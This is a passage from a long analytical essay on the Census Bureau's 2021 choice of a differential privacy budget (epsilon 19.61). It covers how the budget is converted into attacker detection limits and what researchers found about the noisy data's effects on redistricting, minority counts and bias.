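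DSEP made its final choice on June 8, 2021. The next day the Census Bureau (2021) announced a budget of 17.14 for persons and 2.47 for housing, and listed what users had asked for after seeing the April data. It attributed the requests only to "stakeholders" and "data users", without naming them:

| What users reported or asked for | What the Bureau changed |
|---|---|
| Figures for tribal areas and other off-spine places had become less accurate | Redrew the ladder of geographic levels |
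| Errors differed between large and small places, and between diverse and homogeneous ones | Adjusted the step that removes negative counts |
| More accurate race and ethnicity figures | Added budget for race and ethnicity at several levels |
| More accurate figures for towns, townships and tracts | Redrew the ladder and added budget |
| More accurate occupancy rates for housing | Added budget for housing |
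| Nearly perfect figures for blocks | Refused, because no working privacy protection could allow it |

The first two requests concerned the design of the algorithm, and the Bureau met them without adding to epsilon. The next three did raise it. Most of the new budget went to total population and to race by ethnicity, at the level of block groups and above. The whole sequence looks like this:

| Stage | Persons | Housing | Total |
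|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 demonstration, as set in the memorandum | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| The four releases of 2019 and 2020, as the Bureau described them in 2021 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 demonstration | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final setting, June 8, 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The last step is the hardest to reconcile with the Bureau's 2019 promise to use the lowest epsilon that would meet users' legitimate needs. In April 2021 the Bureau announced that 12.2 was enough for redistricting and the Voting Rights Act, the main legal purposes of the data, but eight weeks later it chose 19.61. With the final settings, block groups of 450 to 499 people and towns of 200 to 249 met the accuracy standard, so the system did better than the target required.

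The Bureau answered that the target had never been its only consideration. Tribal governments and small towns also have legitimate needs, and a figure can be accurate enough for drawing districts but useless for planning a school. But once any well-argued request can count as a legitimate need, the principle of using the lowest workable epsilon no longer limits the choice much. The Bureau described the new total as "exponentially higher" than April's, which is mathematically accurate, though it is odd for an agency to publicize its privacy loss in those terms.

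Users also had no chance to examine the final settings before DSEP approved them. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics; July 1 Webinar* (2021) acknowledges that people asked, after the decision, for a way to judge how it affected accuracy. The Bureau published accuracy measurements on July 1. It planned to release demonstration data with the final settings in September, a month after the states were due to receive the actual census data.

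### The next set of tables

The redistricting data were the first product. The Demographic and Housing Characteristics File followed, adding age, sex, family relationships and home ownership. DSEP approved its settings on October 20, 2022. According to the Census Bureau (2022), it received 11 comments in the final round of public feedback, took advice from federal committees and consulted tribes.

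The changes again increased accuracy, though only by small amounts. The Bureau moved school districts closer to the ladder. It also added budget for figures on children's ages and on how they were related to the head of the household, and for several tables at county and tract level, including those on same-sex couples. The Bureau's own researchers had named same-sex marriages among the things that a reconstruction attack might reveal. The people who wanted better statistics about such couples presumably had good reasons, but they were asking for weaker protection of a fact that some couples would prefer to keep private.

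The earlier decision also limited this one. Users wanted better figures on the ages of people in group quarters, but the Bureau could improve them only a little because it had already fixed some of the settings for the redistricting data. Users who made their requests first therefore had an advantage that later users could not fully overcome. DSEP did check privacy this time, and the Bureau reported that protection was comparable to that in the August 2022 demonstration data. The Bureau turned down other requests because, it said, meeting them could have undermined the whole system.

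### Exact figures for tribal areas

The National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, asked the Bureau to keep state-level data for tribal areas invariant. No increase in epsilon could provide this. Abdu and colleagues report that the Bureau refused the request.

According to Abowd and colleagues, the Bureau generally allowed exact figures only where the Constitution required them or the census could not operate without them. Exact figures reduce privacy, and too many of them can make it impossible for the algorithm to complete its search for consistent numbers. Block-level counts of housing units qualified because the Bureau already shares them with local governments to check its address list. Tribal population counts did not qualify on either ground.

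However, the Bureau applied its rule loosely to the states. The Constitution requires only that the noise not change the allocation of House seats, but DSEP made every state's population exact because that was the most transparent and practical way to meet this requirement. The Bureau had a reason to be stricter with tribal areas, since many have few residents and a small total protects each resident's privacy less than a large one. But a tribe whose funding depends on its count could fairly object that the Bureau had relaxed its rule for its own convenience and not for the tribe's needs.

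Tribes got some of what they wanted in June 2021, when the Bureau changed its hierarchy of geographic areas to correct the errors on reservations. But in July 2022 the National Congress of American Indians wrote that the Bureau's earlier consultations had not been meaningful because they were pitched "at far too high literacy levels for a lay audience."

### What users could influence

Besides the code and demonstration data, the Bureau offered webinars, videos and handbooks, and users who took part changed the outcome. Abdu and colleagues credit its efforts but conclude that this openness produced less accountability and trust than the Bureau had hoped for.

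One of their explanations is that epsilon drew attention away from other choices. The Bureau presented a trade-off between privacy and accuracy, measured by a single number, which implied that a best value existed and only had to be found. Users could argue about the number but had much less say over what confidentiality should mean, which harms the Bureau should guard against, or which figures should stay exact. They often did not know which of these the Bureau was free to change.

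This account is right about the larger choices, such as the refusal to the National Congress of American Indians, but less convincing about what users argued over in 2021. By then they were complaining about reservations, townships, diverse neighborhoods and vacant homes, and the Bureau responded by changing the algorithm's design and the division of the privacy budget as well as its total. Some users had learned to look beyond epsilon, but doing so took experience.

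Abdu and colleagues argue that publishing code and data helps only if each community has someone it trusts who can interpret them. The Bureau produced a great deal of material but had few people who could explain the computer scientists' work to the people who use census tables.

The Bureau also withheld the file that outside experts most wanted, which contained the noisy counts before the system removed the negative numbers. Those counts are unbiased and their errors follow a published formula, so statisticians can analyze them properly. The later adjustments depend on the confidential data, which makes the errors in the final tables much harder to calculate. In 2021 more than 50 researchers, technologists and city officials asked for the file. The Bureau at first refused, partly out of concern that more than one "true" set of figures would confuse the public. It released a version based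 on the 2010 data in April 2023. The great advantage of a public epsilon is that anyone can calculate the error, but during the dispute this was possible only for the withheld noisy counts, and not easily for the final tables.

boyd and Sarathy (2022), in *Differential Perspectives*, an essay on the same controversy, attribute part of the distrust to users' discovery that census figures had never been as exact as they looked. No choice of epsilon could have undone that.

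danah boyd, an ethnographer at Cornell University who writes her name in lower case, has since published a book about the people inside the Bureau. boyd (2026), in *Data Are Made, Not Found*, draws on observation of and interviews with hundreds of civil servants. Her access was unusual. She told Hendrix (2026), in *The 'Jenga Politics' Threatening the US Census*, that she had asked to attend any meeting she wanted, and that the head of the Bureau agreed.

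Her main argument is that, over decades, politicians have taken away the Bureau's support while adding to its duties. She calls this "Jenga politics", after the game in which players pull blocks from a wooden tower and stack them on top. She counts data users and well-meaning advocates among the players. In the book, she complains that civil servants get the blame while politicians and advocates "quietly configure what they are able to do" (quoted in Palfrey 2026, *danah boyd, Data Are Made, Not Found*).

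The description fits the rise of epsilon fairly well. Each request for more accuracy was defensible, and because the Bureau could raise the privacy-loss budget, no user had to say whose figures should become less accurate in return.

boyd's sympathies are plain, since she calls the civil servants heroes, and before her research she had advised the Commerce Department on data. Her account is valuable on the pressure that officials were under. It does not relieve them of responsibility for a choice that they had reserved for themselves.

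### Who spoke for respondents

Every request on the Bureau's June 2021 list was for more accuracy or less bias. In almost all the feedback it reported about the 2022 tables, users asked for the same things, although some accepted that protecting confidentiality would cause inconsistencies between tables. The Bureau consulted privacy advocates during these years, but neither announcement mentions anyone who asked for a lower epsilon.

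The incentives make this unsurprising. A town that loses 30 people to noise can see the error in its own table and knows whom to call. If Bob's answers become easier to infer, he will probably never find out, and if somebody misuses them, he can't trace the harm to a decision about block groups. The harm is also hypothetical for most people, while the town's error is certain. About 331 million people had an interest in the privacy guarantee, but hardly any of them had a reason to spend time learning about it.

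Some data users, however, also spoke for respondents. The National Congress of American Indians represents people who are among the easiest to identify in census tables, because there are few of them in most places. It still asked for exact figures, because it judged bad data to be a greater danger to its members than exposure. Organizers who persuade reluctant people to fill in the census made a similar complaint, asking why they should bother if the results were going to be so noisy. A lower epsilon imposed to protect these communities might have gone against what their own representatives wanted.

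But those representatives were answering the question the Bureau had put to them. The demonstration data showed each group how far off its own figures would be. The Bureau published nothing comparable about privacy risk, such as the number of people on a reservation whose race or age an attacker could infer at an epsilon of 4, 12 or 19. In April 2021, a tribal council could compare two versions of its population table but not two levels of risk to its members, so it had no practical way to decide how much accuracy to give up to protect them.

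That left the Bureau to represent respondents. DSEP included the chief privacy officer, and Bureau staff resisted publishing exact block figures, which would have ended the protection. But the committee also included the heads of the programs that produce the data, and it had promised the states their redistricting files by August 16.

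## What an epsilon of 19.61 promises

At an epsilon of 19.61, the definition allows a published result to be up to about 328 million (*e*<sup>19.61</sup>) times as likely with Bob's record in the file as without it. At ε = 1, the limit is 2.7.

Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, compared ratios like this with the advice of the method's inventors. Cynthia Dwork wrote in 2011 that she tended to think of epsilons like 0.01, 0.1 or, in some cases, the natural logarithm of 2 or 3 (about 0.7 or 1.1). Frank McSherry, another inventor, called an epsilon of 14 per day in an Apple product "relatively pointless". Muralidhar and Ruggles concluded that the 2020 data offered neither privacy nor accuracy.

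They also mistakenly described the ratio as the odds of disclosure against non-disclosure. It compares how likely the same result is under two versions of the file, and 328 million is only its upper limit, so actual results may all fall far below it. The National Academies also had trouble with this ratio, and explain in a footnote to their 2023 review that they removed an earlier statement about what the Bureau's epsilon implied for it.

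Judson and Feigenbaum (2022), in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, use 19.61 as an example of a technical number that contains a policy choice. They argue that outsiders can debate whether to use differential privacy much more easily than which epsilon to use. The 19.61 figure supports their argument, because much of its size comes from the way the Bureau calculated it.

### Rho, delta and the conversion

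With Laplace noise, the ratio stays below *e*<sup>ε</sup> whatever figure the agency publishes. The Bureau's final system drew its noise from a whole-number version of the bell curve, for which the ratio keeps growing as the noise drawn gets larger. In Bob's block of 30 people, if the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, a published figure of 33 is about 6 times as likely with Bob's record as without it, and a figure of 40 is about 190 times as likely. No finite epsilon limits the ratio for every possible figure, although noise of +10 or more occurs less than once in a hundred billion draws.

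One remedy is to add a small allowance, called delta (δ), to the inequality:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Delta lets very unlikely results exceed the ratio. The Bureau set it at 10<sup>−10</sup>, or one in ten billion. With bell-curve noise, the ratio grows gradually as results get rarer, so delta is not the chance that the protection fails completely. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) warn in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* that people often misinterpret delta.

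The Bureau tracked its budget in rho (ρ), which belongs to a different measure called zero-concentrated differential privacy. This measure limits averages of the ratio over all possible results, including averages that give the largest ratios extra weight. Formally, the Rényi divergence of order λ, which measures how far apart the two sets of possible results are, must be at most ρλ for every λ above 1. A smaller rho means more protection. If one record can change a single count by at most one, noise with standard deviation σ gives ρ = 1/(2σ²), so the noise in the example above has a rho of 0.25.

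Rhos add across tables, as epsilons do. The redistricting data used a rho of 2.56 for persons and 0.07 for housing, a total of 2.63. The Bureau divided that total among a vast number of counts. If it had used all of it on one count, the standard deviation of the noise would have been only 0.44 people.

To announce an epsilon, the Bureau had to convert rho, and the answer depends on delta. One standard formula, which JASON's *Consistency of Data Products and Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* (2022) gives, is ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). With a rho of 2.63 it produces these values:

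| Delta | Epsilon |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 13.6 |
| 10<sup>−10</sup> | 18.2 |
| 10<sup>−15</sup> | 21.7 |

The noise is identical in all three rows. An agency that wanted a smaller headline number could simply choose a larger delta.

*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) explains where 19.61 came from. The Bureau used a slightly tighter formula to convert the budgets for persons and housing separately, rounded the results to 17.14 and 2.47, and added them. Adding the rhos first and converting once gives 17.44 at the Bureau's chosen delta, a figure the Bureau's own budget document also lists. Since *e*<sup>17.44</sup> is about 38 million, the order of the arithmetic alone made the alarming ratio nearly nine times larger.

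### What an attacker could detect

Terada and colleagues avoid this conversion by asking how well an attacker could infer a person's answer. Suppose Alice knows everyone's census answers except Bob's, and knows that Bob reported either "White" or "Some Other Race". She uses the results to decide which. Her false positive rate, α, is how often she would conclude "Some Other Race" if he had reported "White". Her detection rate is how often she would conclude "Some Other Race" if he had reported it. If she could learn nothing about Bob's answer from the results, the two rates would be equal.

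Under differential privacy without a delta, her detection rate can be no higher than

$$\min\left(e^{\varepsilon}\alpha,\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\alpha)\right)$$

The first term follows from the definition, because the results that lead Alice to conclude "Some Other Race" can be at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times as likely under one version of the file as under the other. The second term applies the same rule to the results that lead her to conclude "White".

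At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the first term is 2.7 × 0.01, so Alice can detect the truth at most 2.7 percent of the time. At ε = 4.25, *e*<sup>ε</sup> is about 70 and the limit is about 70 percent. At ε = 19.61, the first term is far above 1, and the second gives a limit of 99.9999997 percent, which is effectively no limit.

Terada and colleagues calculated the limit that a rho of 2.63 imposes directly, then found the epsilon that would impose the same one. Kifer and colleagues had already published nearly identical limits in 2022. They had also simulated the Bureau's actual noise, with a million draws under each version of the file, to see how often the best possible test would succeed:

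| False positive rate | Limit on detection from rho | Epsilon with the same limit | Detection in the simulation | Limit at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 4.25 | 49% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 95% | 2.94 | 74% | 14% |
| 10% | 96% | 3.18 | 84% | 27% |

These figures show that the 328 million is misleading and that the critics overstated how weak the guarantee was, but the critics were right that it was much weaker than the textbook version. Even the lowest equivalent, 2.94, is well above 1.1, so the guarantee isn't strong by the inventors' standards. Suppose that one person in twenty in Bob's position would report "Some Other Race". If Alice tested at a false positive rate of 1 percent and detected 70 percent of true cases, she would be right about 79 percent of the time when she concluded that Bob had reported it. At ε = 1, she would be right at most 13 percent of the time.

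Each equivalent epsilon holds only at its own false positive rate, so it would also be a mistake to call 4.25 the system's true epsilon. The equivalent is lowest at a rate of about 5 percent and rises as false positives become rarer than that. For ordinary bell-curve noise, which Terada and colleagues use as an approximation, it is 3.89 at a rate of 1 percent and about 5.4 at a rate of one in a thousand. An agency could therefore advertise only the 2.94. Terada and colleagues suggest publishing the range over a stated interval, which for rates of 1 to 10 percent is 2.93 to 4.25. Somebody still has to choose the interval, but a false positive rate describes something an attacker would care about, unlike a delta of one in ten billion.

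### Proven limits and measured risks

The 70 percent is an upper limit, and it assumes Alice knows far more than most real attackers would. She knows every other person's answers, has narrowed Bob's down to two possibilities, and can use the noisy counts from every level of geography.

The ceiling also varies with what she wants to learn. Suppose she knows everything about Bob except which block he lives on within his block group. Only the block-level counts can help her, and they received about 4 percent of the budget for persons. By the same bell-curve approximation, she could detect the right block only about 3 percent of the time at a false positive rate of 1 percent, which is close to the limit that ε = 1 would set. Kifer and colleagues make this point more generally, objecting to the common belief that differential privacy offers only a single coarse guarantee summed up in one number.

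In other respects the guarantee is narrower than it looks. It excludes the invariants and covers only the redistricting data. The Bureau sometimes called this budget "global", but JASON thought the term could mislead because later tables would draw on the same census answers. When JASON wrote its report, the Bureau had not yet set a total budget for all the tables.

The Bureau had asked JASON, the group of scientists that had earlier endorsed its warnings about the 2010 data, to review the new system. JASON calculated the detection limit for the published epsilon and judged that it guaranteed little uncertainty for attackers. It then tried many other conversions from rho and lowered the limit to 99.7 percent, but noted that the true figure was lower. Terada and colleagues calculated the limit directly and got 70 percent.

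JASON's figures also show how hard it is to compare the Bureau's successive epsilons. The October 2019 demonstration data had an epsilon of 6.0 with no delta, which limits detection to 99.8 percent. On paper, that is a weaker guarantee than the final data had, even though the Bureau later raised the budget to make the data more accurate. The 2019 limit was also loose, because the Bureau had spread that budget over many counts. The rise from 6.0 to 19.61 therefore reflects both a real loss of protection and a change in accounting method, and readers can't separate the two effects using the epsilons alone.

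JASON reports that the Bureau measured the risk by repeating its reconstruction experiment on data with epsilons of up to 16. At 16, the attack re-identified 8.2 percent of people, compared with 17 percent without noise. The attack did not correct for the noise, so a more sophisticated one might have re-identified more people. But both rates include people whose race anyone could have guessed from their neighbors.

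The Bureau's 2023 results for the most exposed people are more informative. The attack on the 2020 system was right about them only 21.7 percent of the time, which is reassuring about one attack on one kind of information. The ceiling holds for every attack, but it allows for much more harm than anyone has demonstrated.

JASON found the mathematical theory sound but the effect of the chosen settings on actual risk "not well quantified". It could not tell whether the new system fixed the weaknesses that had prompted it. It recommended that the Bureau first set standards for acceptable risk and then test its data against them. The tests could include trying to infer the race of people who differ from most of their block, or trying to find cohabiting couples with children. JASON also wanted tests of more creative attacks than reconstruction.

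This order of work would have been better. DSEP had an accuracy target when it chose epsilon but no comparable target for risk. Without a risk target, no one could tell from the 70 percent ceiling or the measured 21.7 percent whether 19.61 was too high.

Other researchers have since tightened the proofs. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) describes a reanalysis that tracks more exactly how the noise in many separate counts combines. For the national-level counts, it lowered epsilon from 2.63 to 2.32 at a delta of 10<sup>−11</sup>. (The total rho is also 2.63, by coincidence.) The Bureau could instead have kept the original guarantee and reduced the average squared error by about 10 percent. *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026) computes exact limits for the later file on age, sex and households. So the census was somewhat more private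 than the Bureau had been able to prove, although a change from 2.63 to 2.32 would hardly satisfy someone who wanted an epsilon below 1.

### Guidelines, registries and labels

Several groups have tried to make epsilons easier to compare, but none has fixed an acceptable value. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidelines for evaluating differential privacy (SP 800-226). According to Terada and colleagues, NIST recognizes the difficulty with the census figure: a single epsilon with a tiny delta can make a guarantee look much weaker than it is, while a full curve of limits is hard to interpret and compare. NIST advises organizations on how to judge a guarantee but leaves the choice of epsilon to them.

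*We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Dwork and others for an "Epsilon Registry", where organizations would share their epsilons and the reasons behind them. The proposal inspired several attempts, including one by the company Oblivious, and the researcher Damien Desfontaines keeps an informal list. A public registry can embarrass an organization whose epsilon is far out of line with the others. But it only records what organizations chose, and many of them could choose an unsafe value.

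The entries may not be comparable, either. JASON notes that Apple used an epsilon of 4 to collect data on emoji and reset each user's budget every day, so a week's use could add up to 28. A list that showed 4 for Apple and 19.61 for the census would make Apple's system look far more protective than it was. Dibia and colleagues found that existing registries do not always make clear what the guarantee protects, which might be everything about a person or only one day of their activity.

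Their own proposal is a privacy label, modeled on nutrition labels on food. They interviewed 12 specialists, and 11 praised the idea of standard contents for the label. The specialists agreed much less on the numbers, and their suggestions for a normal epsilon ran from 0.001 to 20. Five put the common or ideal value at 4 or less, one said that anything above 10 was "basically no privacy", and another would accept up to 20 for data with many variables.

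As a rough benchmark, the study treats detection rates of 10 to 30 percent as strong protection and 40 to 70 percent as meaningful protection. By that standard, the simulated census noise gives meaningful protection at a false positive rate of 1 percent, where detection was 49 percent, but not at 5 or 10 percent.

A separate panel of 13 privacy experts, including Muralidhar, was more skeptical of epsilon. For *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked the panel how to judge the risk in artificial records that imitate real ones. The panel agreed that epsilon is an adequate measure only when it is close to zero, and that anyone releasing such data should measure the risk directly even if they used differential privacy.

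## The argument over accuracy and voting districts

The Bureau accepted a weaker privacy guarantee in exchange for more accurate tables. Several research teams tested how well those tables served their main legal purpose, drawing voting districts, and at first reached opposite conclusions. They had tested quite different versions of the system and disagreed about what to compare it with.

Small errors matter in redistricting because the law has sharp cutoffs. More than half the states draw congressional districts whose populations differ by at most one person. For state legislative districts, courts presume that a plan is acceptable if the gap between the largest and smallest districts is less than 10 percent of the average district's population. People who challenge a map under the Voting Rights Act generally have to show that they could draw another district where a minority group makes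 up more than half of the voting-age population. They must also show that voting is racially polarized.

### A trial in Dallas County

In *Census TopDown*, Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2022) ran the Bureau's 2018 test code on individual records for Texas instead of using the Bureau's demonstration data. They set epsilon between 0.25 and 2 for all the levels below the nation. Their collaborators had reconstructed the records from the 2010 tables, much as the Bureau's own team had done, so the input only approximated the real census. But because Cohen and colleagues had the input file, they could measure the code's error exactly.

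With an epsilon of 1, population counts for compact districts of about 13,000 people were typically off by a few hundred at most, or roughly 1 to 2 percent. Counts with that much error would be useless to a state that balances its districts to within a single person, but tolerable under a 5 percent limit.

They also tested the usual method for detecting polarized voting. An analyst plots each precinct, the local area in which officials count votes, by its Hispanic share and by the share of its votes that went to a particular candidate. A line through the points then gives an estimate of the candidate's support among Hispanic voters and among everyone else. For Lupe Valdez, who ran in the 2018 Democratic primary runoff for governor, the estimates at an epsilon of 1 were:

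| Treatment of precincts | Hispanic support, no noise | Hispanic support, with noise | Other voters' support, no noise | Other voters' support, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All count equally | 86.9% | 85.3% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| Leave out those with fewer than 10 votes | 84.8% | 84.8% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| Weight by votes cast | 86.6% | 86.5% | 58.8% | 58.7% |

The noise hardly changed any of these averages. But giving every precinct equal weight moved the estimate for other voters by about 11 points even without noise, because 201 of the county's 827 precincts had fewer than ten votes and 99 had none. Cohen and colleagues concluded that analysts should fix this practice whatever the Bureau did. Their results are reassuring, but they come from one large, diverse county and from code that the Bureau later changed a great deal.

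### Thousands of simulated maps

Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The use of differential privacy for census data*, were far more pessimistic. They compared the published 2010 census with the April 2021 demonstration data, which had an epsilon of 12.2, and with an earlier version at 4.5. The average precinct's population differed from the published figure by 18 people at 12.2 and by 33 at 4.5.

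The team then had a computer draw thousands of realistic maps from one version of the data and measured them with another. In Pennsylvania, it drew 10,000 congressional maps from the 12.2 data, keeping every district within 0.1 percent of the average, or about 700 people. When the team measured these maps with the published 2010 populations, 9,915 broke that limit. The districts in the state's real map differed by at most 283 people in the published data, but appeared to differ by as many as 2,287 in the noisy data. Louisiana's state senate map had a maximum deviation of 4.97 percent in the published data and just over 5 percent in both noisy versions, so it would have missed the state's own 5 percent target.

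Kenny and colleagues concluded from results like these that the noise made it impossible to follow "one person, one vote" as courts interpret it. They had used even stronger language in an earlier abstract, calling the data "not of sufficient quality for redistricting purposes". They later conceded that some of the wording in their working paper had been too strong.

The Bureau raised epsilon to 19.61 and changed the algorithm shortly after the team submitted its working paper, partly in response to such criticism. In a postscript, the team repeated its tests on the final version:

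| | ε = 12.2 | ε = 19.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the congressional districts studied | −2,153 to +2,164 people | −216 to +319 people |
| Louisiana's state senate map within 5% | No | Yes |
| Racial bias in precinct populations | Present | Present, about half as large |

An error of 319 people in a congressional district is less than 0.05 percent of its population. The Pennsylvania result came from a version that the Bureau abandoned, not from the real 2020 data. But the remaining bias at precinct level matters because mapmakers build districts out of precincts.

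Cianfarani and Cohen (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data*, extended the test of the final settings from Louisiana's senate to 93 state legislative chambers, with 100,000 simulated maps for each. The problem at first looked worse than it had in Louisiana. In half of the chambers, at least 40 percent of the maps that met a 5 percent limit in the noisy data broke it in the published 2010 data, compared with 23.4 percent in Louisiana's senate.

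The noise in a Louisiana senate district had a standard deviation of only about 93 people out of 116,000, or 0.08 percent. Many maps still failed because the simulation spread district populations evenly across the allowed range, and a map fails if even one of its 39 districts exceeds the 5 percent limit. In Cianfarani and Cohen's simple model of the process, only about one district in 160 exceeds it, but about 22 percent of maps contain at least one such district. Most of these districts would be only slightly over the limit, at 5.05 percent, for example.

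A mapmaker can avoid this by using a slightly stricter limit. With a limit of 4.5 percent in the noisy data, none of Louisiana's 100,000 simulated maps exceeded 5 percent in the published data. The same was true in more than half of the other chambers, and a limit of 4 percent was enough in about 90 percent of them. The stricter limit gives the mapmaker less freedom, but these results disprove the claim that legal state maps had become impossible. The approach doesn't help with congressional districts, where a state that balances populations to within one person has no room for a stricter limit.

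The results on race are less settled. Kenny and colleagues reexamined a voting rights case about the school board in East Ramapo, New York. Of 6,774 simulated maps that had two districts with a Black and Hispanic majority according to the 2010 census, 56 percent appeared to have only one in the 12.2 data, and the final data gave a similar undercount. Cianfarani and Cohen found the opposite in state legislatures. The number of majority-Black districts differed between the two files in 9 percent of simulated maps for Georgia's lower house, and the noisy file nearly always showed more. That share rose to 66 percent when the computer searched for maps with as many such districts as possible. This is expected, because such a search favors districts that barely exceed 50 percent, some of them only because of the noise.

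Kenny and colleagues followed the original court case in counting registered voters and inferred each voter's race from name and address, so the noise affected their result through that inference. Cianfarani and Cohen counted voting-age residents directly, as the Supreme Court usually does. Neither result shows that differential privacy consistently helps or hurts minority voters. Either way, the noise could make a district drawn to be 50.1 percent Black appear to fall short of a majority.

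### Noise or post-processing?

The random noise largely cancels when a mapmaker adds up hundreds of blocks, but errors from post-processing may not. Post-processing was the later step that removed negative counts and made the tables consistent. Cohen and colleagues noticed that compact districts had larger errors than districts assembled from tracts scattered across the county. The adjustments had pushed the counts in neighboring tracts in the same direction, so their errors did not cancel.

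Kenny and colleagues found a related pattern in the April 2021 data. Racially mixed precincts tended to lose people, and homogeneous ones tended to gain them. Moderately Democratic precincts also lost people, probably because party and race are correlated. The team suspected that the cause was the Bureau's accuracy target, which covered the largest racial group in each area. Removing negative counts may also have contributed, since it can add people to empty racial categories and homogeneous precincts have more of these. These patterns explained only 9 to 12 percent of the variation in precinct errors, and most of the rest looked random.

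boyd and Sarathy trace most of the complaints about data quality to post-processing, and trace post-processing to an early decision that the system had to produce records of individual people. The Bureau lacked the time and money to rewrite all the other software that expected such records. It also feared that negative or fractional people would alarm lawyers and judges. So a practical decision about file formats caused much of the bias that critics blamed on differential privacy. Raising epsilon reduced the bias, but Kenny and colleagues doubted that any increase would remove what was left at precinct level, because the system adjusted its figures to other kinds of areas.

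Nobody outside the Bureau could separate the two sources of error properly until April 2023, when it released the noisy counts for 2010. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, then found a neat way to measure the average bias without seeing the confidential answers. Suppose a tract has 100 Hispanic adults, a number only the Bureau knows. The noisy count is 107 and the final published count is 98. Then

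$$\underbrace{98-107}_{\text{anyone can calculate}} = \underbrace{(98-100)}_{\text{final error}} - \underbrace{(107-100)}_{\text{noise}}$$

This is of little use for a single tract, but over thousands of tracts the noise averages out to zero, so the average of the left-hand side estimates the average final error. The Bureau had deleted the noisy counts behind its August 2021 release and had to run the system again. This gave the team two independent runs, so they could calculate how uncertain their estimates were.

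"Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods" found that the noisy counts were too inaccurate to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people, and that post-processing made them considerably more accurate. The final data had almost no bias on average, and their errors were about as large as those from swapping. So the critics who blamed post-processing were only partly right. It systematically distorted some local figures, but the tables would have been much noisier without it. Opposite biases in different kinds of places can cancel out in an average over thousands of places, so the low average bias does not contradict the earlier finding about mixed precincts.

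### Rural and minority populations

In 2021 Mueller and Santos-Lozada argued that the Bureau's proposed method was biased against rural and non-White populations. Noise distorts small counts most, and many rural counties have only a few dozen residents from a particular minority group.

Census noise can have a large effect on ratios such as death rates. Researchers calculate a death rate by dividing the number of deaths, which the noise doesn't affect, by the noisy population count. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, an article on health data, reports that in McCulloch County, Texas, the death rate for Black residents was 24 percent lower with the older census figures than with the noisy ones. In Clarke County, Virginia, the death rate for Hispanic residents was 21 percent higher with the older figures. The rates for White residents changed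 by less than half a percent in both counties. A health official comparing racial groups there could find a disparity that did not exist, or miss a real one.

But these comparisons treat the older figures as correct. In *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census*, Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues (2025) built their own version of swapping from court documents, Bureau publications and conversations with staff, and applied it to artificial 2010 households at rates of 2 and 10 percent. They found large errors in rural areas, as they report Mueller and Santos-Lozada had found under the new system. They had to guess many of the details, so their figures are only estimates of what the Bureau's swapping did. Still, both methods tend to distort figures for small groups most. Swapping does this because it deliberately targets households that stand out from their neighbors. Figures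 for rural minorities were already distorted before 2020, but these groups could first see the distortion when the Bureau released two versions of the same census.

### What to compare the noise with

boyd and Sarathy argue that the critics fell for an illusion, treating any departure from the published 2010 tables as an error although those tables were not the truth either. Bureau leaders knew that outsiders, who had only the swapped file, were comparing "apples and oranges". They assumed that outsiders would report problems and that staff would then check them against the original answers. Many users had not understood this arrangement, and they had no wish to be the government's debuggers.

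Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* that researchers can measure a policy's effect without knowing the true population counts. They argued that when a government replaces one method with another, people are entitled to know what will change, and that courts and mapmakers have always used the figures as published. They knew of no redistricting case after the 2020 census in which anyone had adjusted for the noise.

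They also pointed out that swapping had not changed any block's total or voting-age population. This settles part of the argument in their favor, because it means the Pennsylvania and Louisiana results compare the noisy populations with the original ones, as a Bureau employee would have done. Swapping therefore cannot explain those results.

The comparisons by race remain flawed because swapping changed the racial makeup of blocks. If two independent errors are about the same size, the difference between the two files is typically about 1.4 times as large as either error. Kenny and colleagues later found that the two methods had similar errors in racial counts, so an outsider who blamed the whole difference on the new system would have overstated its random error by roughly 40 percent.

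The argument about policy effects is also weaker than it seems, because it shows only that results will change, and a change may be an improvement. Ballesteros and colleagues found that swapping and differential privacy biased estimates of polarized voting in opposite directions. If one file slightly overstates polarization and the other slightly understates it, the gap between them doesn't show which is more accurate. So boyd and Sarathy are right that a comparison with swapped data cannot establish harm to accuracy by race, though it can establish disruption, as Kenny and colleagues argue. A fair comparison would have required the Bureau to publish how far each method departed from the original answers in each place, but its secrecy about swapping ruled that out.

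In legislative districts, the undercount of Black and Hispanic residents is a far bigger problem for fair representation than the noise. The Bureau estimates that the 2020 census missed 3.30 percent of Black residents and 4.99 percent of Hispanic residents, and overcounted White residents by 0.66 percent. If half the people in a Louisiana senate district of 116,000 were Black and the census missed them at the national rate, it would have left out about 1,900 of them, or about twenty times the typical noise in such a district. The undercount also works against the same groups everywhere, while most of the noise is random.

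Kenny and colleagues agree that the noise was generally no larger than other errors in the census, except in places with small populations. Critics can still object that the government deliberately added the noise on top of those errors. In *Karcher v. Daggett* (1983), the Supreme Court refused to let a state excuse unequal congressional districts because the census was inaccurate anyway. Kenny and colleagues suggest that courts might treat deliberate noise differently from ordinary mistakes.

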